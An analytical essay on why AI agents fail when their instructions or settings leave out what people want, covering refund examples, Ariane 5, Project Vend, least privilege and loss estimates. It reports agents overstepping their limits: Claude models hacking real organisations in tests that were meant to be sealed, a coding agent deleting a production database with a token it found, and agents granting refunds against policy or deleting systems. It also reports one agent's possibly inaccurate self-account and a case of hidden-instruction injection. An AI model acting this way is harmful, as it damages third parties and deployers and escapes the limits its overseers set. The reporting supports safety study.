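*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) lists common faults in the requirements companies write for agents. The requirements tend to describe the normal case and leave out what the agent must refuse. They also describe the database as its designers planned it, while the real records have missing fields and mixed units. The retailer could easily have made both mistakes. Its order database may well list 500 kettles on a single line, and so as a single "item". Song is an independent researcher who offers a method without a controlled experiment,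 but the faults are familiar.

### Older versions of the problem

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The officers who assessed the threat did not believe the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof that the station's program was correct would not have prevented the false alarm, because the designers had not predicted the reflection.

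Smith's reason is that every program rests on a model of its subject, and every model leaves things out, because nobody could compute anything with a complete one. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program corresponds to its model, but Smith writes that there is no theory of how the model corresponds to the world. The program's actions still affect things the model leaves out. For example, a traffic light that detects cars by their metal also controls when bicycles can cross the intersection, though its model leaves them out.

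Smith also asks whose intent a correct program should satisfy. In his example, the people want peace, the president takes this to mean a strong defence, and several steps later a technician has to write a program that distinguishes a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. Krentsel and colleagues' definition of intent implies that the program should satisfy the people entitled to judge its behaviour, who at the retailer would include the wholesale staff.

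Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson studied the problem from the side of the people who write requirements. Their 1997 paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, separates what people want to be true in the world (the requirement), what is true there anyway (domain knowledge) and what the machine must do (the specification). The specification and the domain knowledge together have to imply the requirement. In the refund case:

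- Requirement: customers get their money back for faulty goods, and only for those.
- Domain knowledge: an item that a customer reports as faulty nearly always is.
- Specification: pay the price of any item reported within 30 days.

The assumption that a reported fault means the goods are faulty holds well enough for households. It is false for wholesale buyers, who may honestly report a batch when only some of it is faulty. The agent then still meets its specification but fails to meet the requirement.

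Stated this way, the requirement covers faulty goods, whereas the retailer's instruction covered goods reported as faulty. The refund case therefore involves a false assumption about the world rather than a requirement gap. Which gap a failure belongs to depends partly on how the requirement is worded, so the boundary between the two is less firm than the symbols suggest.

The safety engineer Leveson has reached a similar conclusion about proofs. A blog post by egdaylight connects her with Smith and Jackson and quotes her view that formal verification can show "only the consistency of two formal models".

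Krentsel and colleagues trace the idea to two more fields. In artificial intelligence, John McCarthy's qualification problem is the difficulty of stating every condition under which an intended outcome should hold. "The van will deliver the parcel by noon" is true only if the van has fuel, the road is open and the address exists, and one can always think of another condition. For the refund agent, this is mostly a problem with M.

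The economic theory of incomplete contracts starts from the observation that no contract can cover every relevant contingency. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), by Oliver Hart and John Moore, is part of this literature, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, applies the theory to AI. An agent's instructions are in some ways more like a contract than a program, since they need to be interpreted. But when a contract has a gap, the parties can renegotiate or ask a court what they should reasonably have understood, whereas the refund agent interprets its instruction without consulting anyone and pays immediately.

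### Can anyone certify the gaps closed?

Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that the gaps are closed, though they do not claim that the gaps will always be large.

Certifying that the requirement gap is closed would require knowing what the people responsible think of everything the program might do. They often cannot say this in advance, because it is easier to judge a particular case than to state the general rule behind it. The team admits, for example, that it never thought to write that a store must store what clients give it. People also change their minds about what they want once they see a system at work.

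Developers could instead train a program on past judgments to predict what people would accept. But two programs could give the same answer on every past case and different answers on the next. For example, the rules "always pay" and "pay for single items, but sample a batch" give the same result on all 200 household claims in the retailer's trial.

Reasoning within a model of the world cannot reveal what the model leaves out, and the same question arises for a larger model. Tests in the real world help, but some conditions are too rare or too dangerous to test, and others do not exist yet. A deployed program may also change the conditions, because people adapt to it.

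These arguments seem right, but few companies could certify that their written procedures capture everything they want, and most function well enough anyway. The danger depends on what the specification leaves out.

Much of the gap between what is specified and what is wanted may consist of rules that nobody has written. Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, describe a financial firm whose assistant reads a news item containing hidden instructions and drafts an email telling a client to wire money. This is an attack, so the assistant was not acting as designed. They point out that a rule against turning news into recommendations would have been easy to express and enforce, but no one had written it. They attribute such omissions to the lack of an engineering discipline for writing these rules, with a shared vocabulary and design principles, although their survey of existing systems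 is informal.

The rule about samples was just as easy to write, and the retailer could have drawn it from the wholesale staff's past settlements. Krentsel and colleagues note that an existing program is a useful guide for its replacement because it contains earlier decisions about unusual cases. Old records could guide an agent in the same way, but they would not cover situations that had never come up or show which customs the staff no longer wanted to keep.

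### Whether better models close the gap

The main objection to this is that people cope with incomplete instructions every day. A new clerk with the same refund instruction would probably have asked somebody before paying out $15,000, and a capable enough language model might too. The retailer would then not need to write everything down.

Some evidence suggests that models can infer what people want. *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) tested whether agents could work out what the person instructing them meant and act on it. An agent built on GPT-4o did about 9% better than human participants at choosing feasible actions and about 7% better at choosing optimal ones. An agent built on DeepSeek-R1 came close to the humans on feasibility, while one built on the smaller Gemma-3-27B fell short. These models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. With the better of two prompting methods,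 GPT-4o did 68% better on optimal actions than with the other, a much larger difference than the one between GPT-4o and people.

An agent that can tell something is wrong may not need to infer the right answer. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) offers a standard for this. A user who asks an agent to cancel "the reservation" under some name assumes that there is exactly one. The agent's evidence is the set of world states that could have produced what it has observed. If a search returns two reservations, every state in that set has two, so the evidence refutes the user's assumption. The agent may cancel once it has established that only one reservation fits or the user has said which one they mean. It may also go ahead if it tells the user about the doubt while the cancellation can still be undone.

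The refund agent had evidence of this sort. Its instruction was written for reports about an item in the ordinary sense, but the order record showed 500 kettles. The agent could have stopped there without knowing anything about wholesale practice. Better models seem most likely to help with recognising unusual cases, since that takes less knowledge than settling them.

Raghavan and Schneier wrote in September 2026 that AI is not yet skilled at grasping unstated context. In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026), they predict that models will get better at avoiding this kind of failure, much as they got better at resisting hidden instructions.

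Krentsel and colleagues expect the gaps to remain as agents become more capable, but to change in kind. Agents would resolve the common, well-documented discrepancies, leaving those that involve rare conditions, complex interactions or knowledge specific to one organisation. A storage agent might learn how deletion normally works but miss whether deleted files should stay deleted after someone restores a backup, which only the owner of the files can decide. One retailer might sample a faulty batch while another refunds it in full to keep a large customer, and an agent could not tell from general knowledge which of the two it works for. This is a forecast, and they call for research to measure how the frequency of such gaps, and how serious they are, change with capability.

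More capable agents find more ways to satisfy the letter of a request. Willison called Anthropic's Fable model "relentlessly proactive" after asking it to track down a stray scroll bar. The model opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tools, built a page to reproduce the bug and set up a local web server. It found the bug, and there is no report of any damage. Schneier and Raghavan quote a warning from the Chinese developer Moonshot that its latest model may show "excessive proactiveness" and make unexpected decisions for the user. Agents were much more persistent in the test runs that reached real companies.

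More tools also give agents more ways to go beyond a request. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in delegated work, has a category for agents that start more sub-agents than the user approved or give them wider permissions than the user granted, neither of which an older chatbot could do.

Both sides could be right, because a model can understand a wish without acting on it. The model behind the key-value store had very likely learned in training that databases store data. It took the shortcut because Jitskit rewarded speed and nothing in the loop penalised the omission. Krentsel and colleagues accept that agents have broad knowledge, but argue that nobody can count on them to apply it when the requirements are incomplete.

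In a more ambiguous case, Liu and colleagues gave the agent a memory budget of 8 GB. Its first working store used all 8 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the evaluation. An engineer would normally have left some headroom. When the team added a headroom field to the specification, the same agent left about 15% free. Liu and colleagues stress that the fix was a better specification rather than a smarter agent, though a smarter agent might have left the headroom unprompted.

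The objection is stronger for business agents like the refund agent than for Jitskit, because no score rewards them for paying out. A better model would probably stop more often at an order for 500 kettles. It would help less where nothing in the records looks unusual and only the staff know the relevant custom.

### The genie coefficient

In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) propose a coefficient to measure the gap between what a user asked an AI to do and what it did, judged by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. The name plays on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality, but the genie coefficient has no formula yet. The proposal is a magazine essay, first published in *IEEE Spectrum*, and gives no results for any model.

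The essay describes two kinds of failure that such a measure should cover. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas his wish, takes a request literally and produces something the user didn't want. Asked to deal with spam calls, it might change the user's phone number. A "golem" genie achieves what the user wanted but does damage along the way, for instance by posing as millions of buyers to get one concert ticket. The batch refund resembles a Dionysus genie's work, while the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation behaved more like a golem. Schneier and Raghavan exclude plain errors and attackers' hidden instructions, so the failures they discuss are close to those of agents that act as designed.

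Testers could measure this gap with a benchmark whose tasks each contain a trap, a choice that satisfies the words of the request but a reasonable person would reject. The agent would work in a sealed copy of a real system, with tools it could misuse and some tasks that nobody could complete honestly. The score would reflect the agent's worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. Testers would also run the same model in several harnesses to find out which limits make a difference. They would have to measure whether the agent gets its work done, because otherwise a model could earn a perfect score by refusing everything or asking endless questions.

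EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026), a reply in a personal newsletter, disputes that such a measure is missing, on the grounds that people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared. Schneier and Raghavan themselves mention existing benchmarks for reward hacking in coding agents and for unpredictable behaviour in customer support, but they argue that nothing yet ties this work together.

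A harder problem is deciding what a reasonable person would reject. Somebody has to write this down for each task, so the benchmark is itself a set of requirements that stands in for intent, and it has its own requirement gap. The answer can also differ between trades. A clerk who had only dealt with households might refund the whole batch in good faith, while a wholesale clerk would ask for a sample. Schneier and Raghavan partly allow for this when they suggest giving an agent the same request in several contexts, each with a different reasonable response. For the refund agent, this would mean giving the same instruction for a household order and a wholesale order, and checking whether the agent treats them differently.

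## How a new business setting breaks an agent's assumptions

Running the same instruction on a household order and a wholesale order is a good test, but only someone who already sees these as two settings would think of it. The retailer saw wholesale accounts as just more customers for the same kettles.

An agent's setting has changed when the agent meets a condition that was absent when the people responsible accepted its behaviour, and that would have changed their decision. One can check for this by keeping the agent and its instruction the same, changing only the condition, and asking those people whether they would still accept the result. For example, an order for 500 kettles would change their opinion of a refund, but a new logo on the retailer's website would not.

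An agent's setting can change even when the agent stays in place. Krentsel and colleagues point out that assumptions about an environment become outdated as software, hardware and operating procedures change, so the model gap can widen even if nobody changes the agent. They recommend that developers document, monitor and version the important assumptions, much as programmers do with code.

### The operational design domain

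The car industry writes such assumptions down as a system's operational design domain. SAE International's J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into levels, gives weather, geography, time of day, and road and traffic features as examples of these conditions. A carmaker might restrict an automated motorway driving system to dry, divided roads in daylight, at no more than 60 kilometres an hour. A car about to leave its domain has to hand over to a driver or, at the higher levels, bring itself to a safe stop. The car therefore also needs a way to detect that one of the conditions is about to fail.

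The refund agent's domain could be defined in a few lines. The agent would handle no more than 100 claims a day, only from household accounts, for single items and on orders under $500, and would send everything else to a clerk. The order for 500 kettles would have broken three of these limits.

General-purpose agents seldom have anything like this, partly because suppliers sell them on the promise that they can handle almost any task, and often cannot see where customers use them. J3016 has a level without a restricted domain, for cars that can drive wherever a competent human driver could. Suppliers often present general-purpose agents in a similar way, though nobody has shown that the agents perform acceptably wherever a competent employee would.

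Business conditions are also harder to detect than physical ones. A car can measure rain and look up its position on a map, but no sensor can detect that a customer belongs to a trade where buyers and sellers settle claims over faulty batches by checking a sample. Older business software often accidentally limited the cases it accepted, because a form with room for a single article number could not take a claim for a batch. An agent that accepts plain language can take that claim even if it was not designed to handle it.

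Regulation has a similar difficulty. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act rests on the unstated assumptions that people can draw a meaningful boundary around an AI system when they deploy it and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. The paper argues that these assumptions break easily for agents that act and adapt on their own.

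A deployer can still write a domain for its own use of an agent. The retailer knew what it sold and to whom, so it could have listed those conditions. But the list would have been useful only if the sales team had consulted it before opening wholesale accounts, or if software had enforced it.

### Six kinds of change

Changes of setting come in at least six kinds. The refund agent could meet each of them without any change to its instruction or tools:

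| Kind of change | What happens in the refund case | Assumption that stops being true |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | The shop starts selling pans in sets of six at one price. A customer reports a loose handle, and the agent refunds the whole set | One line in an order is one article |
| New counterparties | Wholesale buyers open a few cartons and report the batch | Whoever reports a fault has seen it in everything they claim for |
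| New rules | A new law requires sellers to report overheating appliances to a safety authority. The agent refunds the customer and closes the case | A refund settles the matter |
| New connected systems | The warehouse starts scrapping any batch with ten refunds for defects | A refund affects only money |
| Higher volume | After a holiday sale, claims rise from 20 a day to 2,000, and the clerk who used to skim the daily list gives up | Somebody would notice an odd refund |
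| Changes the agent causes | Customers tell each other that the shop pays within seconds, and more of them report faults they would once have ignored | People complain only when it is worth the trouble |

These kinds of change often happen together, as they did with the move into wholesale. New rules differ from most of the other changes because they can change what people want from the agent without changing the facts. Krentsel and colleagues would call the result a requirement gap.

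For an agent, the more useful distinction is whether the change shows up in any data it receives. The order record shows the set of pans, as it showed the 500 kettles. The refund agent's data doesn't include the warehouse's scrapping rule or the fact that the clerk gave up, so a much more capable model would pay the same refunds.

Changes that the agent causes are particularly hard to test for in advance. A trial on old claims uses reports from customers who had dealt only with clerks. Customers change their behaviour after they have dealt with the agent, when the trial is already over.

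### Ariane 5 flight 501

The classic case of software reused outside its original conditions is the first flight of Ariane 5, a European rocket, on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at about 3,700 metres, the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded. An inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions published its report on the causes that July.

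Ariane 5 had two identical units that measured its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby. Both ran the same software, which the engineers had reused from Ariane 4 almost unchanged.

Part of that software aligned the unit before launch. Its results were meaningless after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This let the launch team resume quickly if a countdown stopped in its last seconds, instead of repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature. The board presumed the engineers had kept it because changing software that worked well on Ariane 4 seemed unwise.

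The alignment software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded this limit and the conversion produced an error.

The programmers had identified seven variables at risk of this sort of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They had reasoned that these three values were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was correct for Ariane 4.

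The active unit then reported a failure and shut down, as its specification required after any such error. That made sense for a random hardware fault, because the other unit would probably still be working. But the backup had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The active unit's last output was diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. This turned the rocket so sharply into the airflow that the boosters began to separate, which triggered the self-destruct system.

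No component had broken. The velocity limit was in effect part of an operational design domain, but nobody had recorded it where the Ariane 5 engineers would find it. The board found no justification in the source code for leaving the variables unprotected. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' requirements. In the full ground simulations, engineers used software stand-ins for the units. After the explosion, a simulation with the real software and the Ariane 5 trajectory reproduced the failure.

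Similarly, keeping a practice that had worked well seemed safer to the retailer than re-examining it. But the rocket engineers' problem was easier in one respect, because they could have compared the limit of 32,767 with the values expected on the new trajectory. The refund agent's instruction contains no limit that a wholesale order would visibly exceed.

### Holiday labels and a good review

CNBC reported two business cases in March 2026. Both are second-hand accounts of unnamed firms, so they are weaker evidence than the inquiry into Ariane 5.

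In one case, a drinks manufacturer introduced holiday labels, which changed the inputs to its production system. The system treated the unfamiliar labels as defects and ordered excess production. If its job was to reject any container without the usual label, it acted nearly as designed, since replacing rejected goods would have been correct at any other time of year. If its job was to recognise the product under any label, it misread its input and was faulty. It is unclear from the published account which job it had, but either way the manufacturer knew about the holiday labels before the system encountered them.

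In the other case, a customer service agent began granting refunds outside company policy after a good review. The agent may have changed its own setting, if its earlier generosity led to the praise that then influenced its decisions. Unlike the invented refund agent, which followed its rule throughout, this agent broke a recorded policy.

Starbucks' stock-counting tool is a contrasting case. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* that the company dropped it after nine months. Company sources had told Reuters that the app often miscounted or mislabelled items, and a shift supervisor said it was inaccurate from the start and got worse. A tool that miscounts milk in the setting it was bought for is faulty, so the harm can be explained without a change of setting. The supervisor also said that stores had to rearrange their storage for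 the app. Adapting a workplace to a machine is a reasonable way to keep the machine within its domain, but here it took staff time and evidently did not help enough.

### A test environment that was not sealed

In the cases so far, an assumption was unrecorded or out of date, but in a set of tests at Anthropic, the agent's instructions included an assumption that was false from the start.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. The exercises that led to the incidents required models to break into an invented organisation's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation partner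 had left the connection open without either of them knowing. Across six of the runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The two that Anthropic had reached by publication had not noticed anything.

This outcome was rare even where it was possible: it occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. It occurred only when certain conditions coincided. In four of the six runs, for example, the invented company had the same name as a real website.

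In a sealed exercise, the models' behaviour would have been what the testers asked for. The open connection turned the same behaviour into an attack on outsiders. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people want. The instructions also lacked anything like an operational design domain. They described what the environment was supposed to be but did not specify which systems belonged to the exercise. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

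A later assessment by Anthropic makes this explanation less convincing. The company found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding any others of similar severity. It also withdrew some of its claims about the models' beliefs because it had relied too much on what the models wrote in their reasoning. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task.

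The evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted a model from a point in a recorded run and edited the information it had received. This keeps the agent fixed and changes only the signs of what setting it is in. The models responded differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.
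- Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Stronger signs of a real environment made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- An internal research model had stopped by itself after concluding that its target was real. In most of the reruns it carried on, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

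When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the same information piece by piece, without the preceding run, they were much more likely to think it came from a real system. The model could evidently recognise the change of setting, but was worse at this in the middle of a task.

A false assumption therefore explains Opus 4.7's conduct better than Mythos 5's. Opus 4.7 had a wrong idea of its scope and responded when that idea came into doubt. Correcting the assumption was mostly not enough for Mythos 5, which suggests that it would fail the test for acting as designed, even though its instructions were wrong. Anthropic also reports that its pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within scope.

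### A shop in two offices

Project Vend is closer to ordinary business. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had an agent run a small shop, and later versions served different customers.

In the first phase, which it reported in June 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office, with a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. According to Willison, in *Project Vend*, Anthropic instructed the agent to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The agent could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers through the office's messaging system.

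The shop had lost money by the end of the month. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the agent repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts when employees asked. Anthropic writes that mischievous employees goaded the agent into some of these sales.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set business goals and approve strategies. The shops also expanded to New York and London. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways fell by half, and the business became profitable.

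The system then moved to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The newspaper's headline puts the loss in the hundreds of dollars. Gardhouse and colleagues describe it as the same system that had improved so much in Anthropic's offices. If so, the most obvious difference was the customers.

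The comparison between the two offices is informal, because journalists writing about an agent have good reason to see what they can get out of it, and the offices may have differed in other ways that nobody recorded. The agent was also not strictly acting as designed, because it had instructions to make a profit and customers were trying to exploit it. But good results with one group of customers were little help in predicting how it would do with another, even though the product, business and language were much the same. A company that had tested such an agent only on its own staff would have had no warning that it might do worse with other customers.

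Andon Labs has since changed the setting much further. In April 2026 it opened a boutique in San Francisco on a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run it. The customers are now members of the public, and a bad decision can lose far more money than one about a tray of metal cubes.

### The same tasks with a less forthcoming user

Controlled experiments can isolate a single change. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang et al., 2025), a study from the customer-management software company Salesforce, tested agents on simulated company records. The tasks covered sales, customer service and price quotations, for firms selling to consumers and firms selling to other businesses.

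In one version, the agent received everything it needed in a single request. In the other, a simulated user held back some of the details, and the agent had to ask for them over several turns. The leading agents succeeded on about 58% of the tasks in the first version and about 35% in the second, so the change in how users communicated reduced their successes by around two fifths.

Huang and colleagues also found that the agents showed almost no awareness of confidentiality when they had no instruction about it. Adding an instruction helped, but often made the agents worse at their tasks. A new rule can therefore affect work it doesn't mention, so deployers need to retest the whole agent after even a seemingly small addition.

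The study measures failed tasks rather than harm, and a failed task may do none. Its agents date from the first half of 2025, and current ones would presumably score higher in both versions. The difference between the versions may not have shrunk, though, because an agent can improve on average and still depend heavily on how its users behave.

### Whether general-purpose agents adapt better

The Ariane 5 software had no way to detect that it was on a different rocket. A language model might well recognize that an order for 500 kettles is unusual, so agents might handle a change of setting better than the software they replace.

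Language models can handle trivial differences, such as a date in an unexpected format, that cause older programs to fail. The second phase of Project Vend also shows that the same business can go much better with newer models and more supervision, although it is unclear from the design how much each contributed. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about this result, partly because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

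However, adaptability removes a safeguard. Suppose the retailer receives 100 claims of a kind it never planned for. A rigid program might reject 95 and wrongly pay 5, while a good agent might settle 90 correctly and wrongly pay 10. In this invented example, the agent is far more useful but makes twice as many wrong payments. The program's rejections would have annoyed customers, but the retailer could have noticed from them that something had changed.

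Deployers' habits also affect how often an agent fails. People usually check a program they know is rigid before giving it new work, but if an agent has handled the last three changes, they may be tempted to make a fourth without a review. An agent that fails half as often per change as a rigid program would still fail as many times if its deployer made twice as many changes.

The objection is strongest for changes that the agent can see and acts on. It is much weaker for changes that don't appear in the agent's data, such as the warehouse's scrapping rule.

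## How an agent's authority sets the size of the harm

Even where a better model would not help, the retailer can limit how much the refund agent may pay out without human review. Six national cyber security agencies from five countries state more generally, in the Australian Signals Directorate's May 2026 guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, that the privileges an organisation gives an agent directly determine the level of risk it can introduce.

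### Capability, autonomy and two kinds of authority

People often run together four properties of an agent:

- **Capability** is what the agent could do if it had suitable tools.
- **Autonomy** is how long it acts before a person checks its work.
- **Granted authority** is what the deployer meant the agent to be allowed to do.
- **Effective authority** is everything that its credentials and the systems it can reach in fact let it do.

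The language model in the refund agent can probably write a program that empties a bank account, but this capability does no damage because the agent has no tool for running programs. A ten-line script that deletes old files every night has almost no capability, but it may still have the authority to wipe a disk. Autonomy is different from both capability and authority. An agent that answers questions about kettles all weekend without supervision has a lot of autonomy, but it can do less harm than one that works for a minute with access to the payroll.

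An agent's granted authority differs from its effective authority when the software doesn't match the deployer's intention. For example, the refund agent might log in to the payment system with the finance department's account. The retailer means it to pay refunds, but the login also lets it pay suppliers and change bank details. Adding "only pay refunds" to the instruction clarifies the agent's granted authority but doesn't change its effective authority.

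A change of setting can also widen an agent's effective authority without any change to its permissions. The move into wholesale did this because the limit was "up to the order's value" and wholesale orders are larger. A review that checked only for changed permissions would have missed the increase.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The traditional remedy is the principle of least privilege, which computer scientists usually credit to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Under this principle, every program and user should have only the access the job requires. The six agencies describe this as limiting access to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed. For the refund agent, this could mean a login that lets it read orders, send refunds only to the card the customer used, and pay no more than a fixed sum.

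Agents often have much more access than a task needs because they inherit a person's credentials. An employee's account covers all of that employee's duties. A wholesale manager's login might allow its user to open accounts, change prices and extend credit, while settling a claim requires only the order record and a payment. The manager knows which powers belong to which task and could be fired for misusing them. Only its model and instructions can keep an agent with the same login within those limits, because the software doesn't enforce them. The agent's actions also appear in the logs under a trusted name, which can delay detection.

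Organisations often give agents broad authority because it is convenient. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent.

Excess authority becomes more dangerous when other people can direct it. Security specialists use Norm Hardy's term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own authority to do something for a person who lacks that authority. The agencies describe an agent with broad write access to company devices, which it needs to install software updates. A user outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this.

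The user in the scenario is a malicious insider, but a junior employee trying to free up disk space could have sent the same request in good faith. The same safeguard is missing in both cases. At every request, the system needs to check what the user is allowed to do, as well as what the agent is allowed to do.

### A simple estimate of loss

A rough formula shows how much authority matters compared with the other things a deployer can control:

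loss = requests per day × share handled wrongly × amount the agent can commit × days until noticed

Suppose the invented retailer has grown and now handles 400 household claims and 40 wholesale claims a day. The limit in the last row lets the agent pay up to $500 on a claim, and a clerk has to approve any amount above that.

| | Requests per day | Handled wrongly | Amount per claim | Loss per day | Loss over 14 days |
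|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 400 | 0.5% | $60 | $120 | $1,680 |
| Wholesale | 40 | 5% | $12,000 | $24,000 | $336,000 |
| Wholesale with a $500 limit | 40 | 5% | $500 | $1,000 | $14,000 |

The agent makes two mistakes a day in every row. Its error rate is ten times as high on wholesale claims, but it handles a tenth as many of them. The difference between $120 and $24,000 comes entirely from the amount it can commit.

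The payment limit divides the wholesale loss by 24. To get the same reduction without it, the retailer would need either a better model that cut the error rate from 5% to about 0.2%, or better monitoring that caught the problem within 14 hours. Either might be possible, but the limit is one line in the settings, and it works even if the retailer can't predict what the agent will get wrong.

The last row does assume that the clerk catches every mistake above $500. The formula has other weaknesses:

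- It uses averages, so it hides the single $200,000 order that could do more damage than a fortnight of ordinary mistakes.
- It treats the error rate as stable. An agent that misapplies a rule will misapply it to every similar claim, so a new type of customer could push the rate for that type close to 100%.
- The terms affect each other. People notice large losses sooner than small ones, which would make 14 days too pessimistic for wholesale.
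- It ignores recovery. A wholesale buyer who wants to keep the account may well return the money.

More seriously, the formula leaves out irreversible harm. If an agent destroys the only copy of something, all the damage happens at once, so it makes no sense to multiply by the days until somebody notices. The formula also counts only the deployer's losses. If a household gets a $40 refund for an overheating kettle and nobody warns the other buyers, the retailer's books show only the $40 loss, even if another kettle starts a fire in someone else's kitchen.

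### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A case from April 2026 shows how much granted and effective authority can differ. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane describes how a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, the small company he founded. Car-rental firms use its software for bookings, payments and customer records. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 24 April.

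The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system where programmers try out changes. A credential did not match, and the agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent Railway a single request, which deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold the production database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place.

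Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that he had no idea it could also delete data. PocketOS had therefore never granted the agent any authority over its live database, but the agent's effective authority included everything it could do with a token from any file it could read.

Crane blames Railway for offering only all-powerful tokens. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that the company also offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. By both accounts, the easiest token to create was far too powerful for the job.

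Railway eventually recovered the deleted database. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, his newest usable backup was three months old. Rental firms had customers arriving on a Saturday morning and no record of their bookings, and he spent the day helping to rebuild these from payment histories, calendars and emails. Early reports such as The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* therefore describe a partial restoration with large gaps. Abdelwahab writes that the customer now has all its data again. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's confirmation of 27 April and describes the restoration as apparently complete.

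Fast detection made little difference here. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the damage was already complete. Railway could undo it because it also keeps off-site copies for disaster recovery, which the agent's request had not destroyed.

The agent fails the four-part test for acting as designed. Nobody attacked it, but nobody asked it to delete anything either, and Crane says it broke rules that PocketOS and Cursor had given it. One of these banned destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule does not cover deleting a storage volume. But the agent also quoted a rule against guessing, and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane calls this explanation a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model will produce a plausible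 account of its behaviour whether or not the account is accurate. Nothing suggests that PocketOS had ever accepted an agent using credentials it happened to find.

Railway's interface for programs comes closer to passing the test than the agent does. Abdelwahab explains that it had always run whatever operation a program requested once the program identified itself. That suited deployment scripts, because the people who wrote them knew what they wanted to delete. Deletions made on Railway's website took effect only after 48 hours, but the interface for programs had no such delay. Agents then began using that interface, and their requests were less predictable than those of scripts. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too.

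### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon rejects much of the press reporting on its coding agent, Kiro. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a *Financial Times* article based on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, reportedly let Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally requires.

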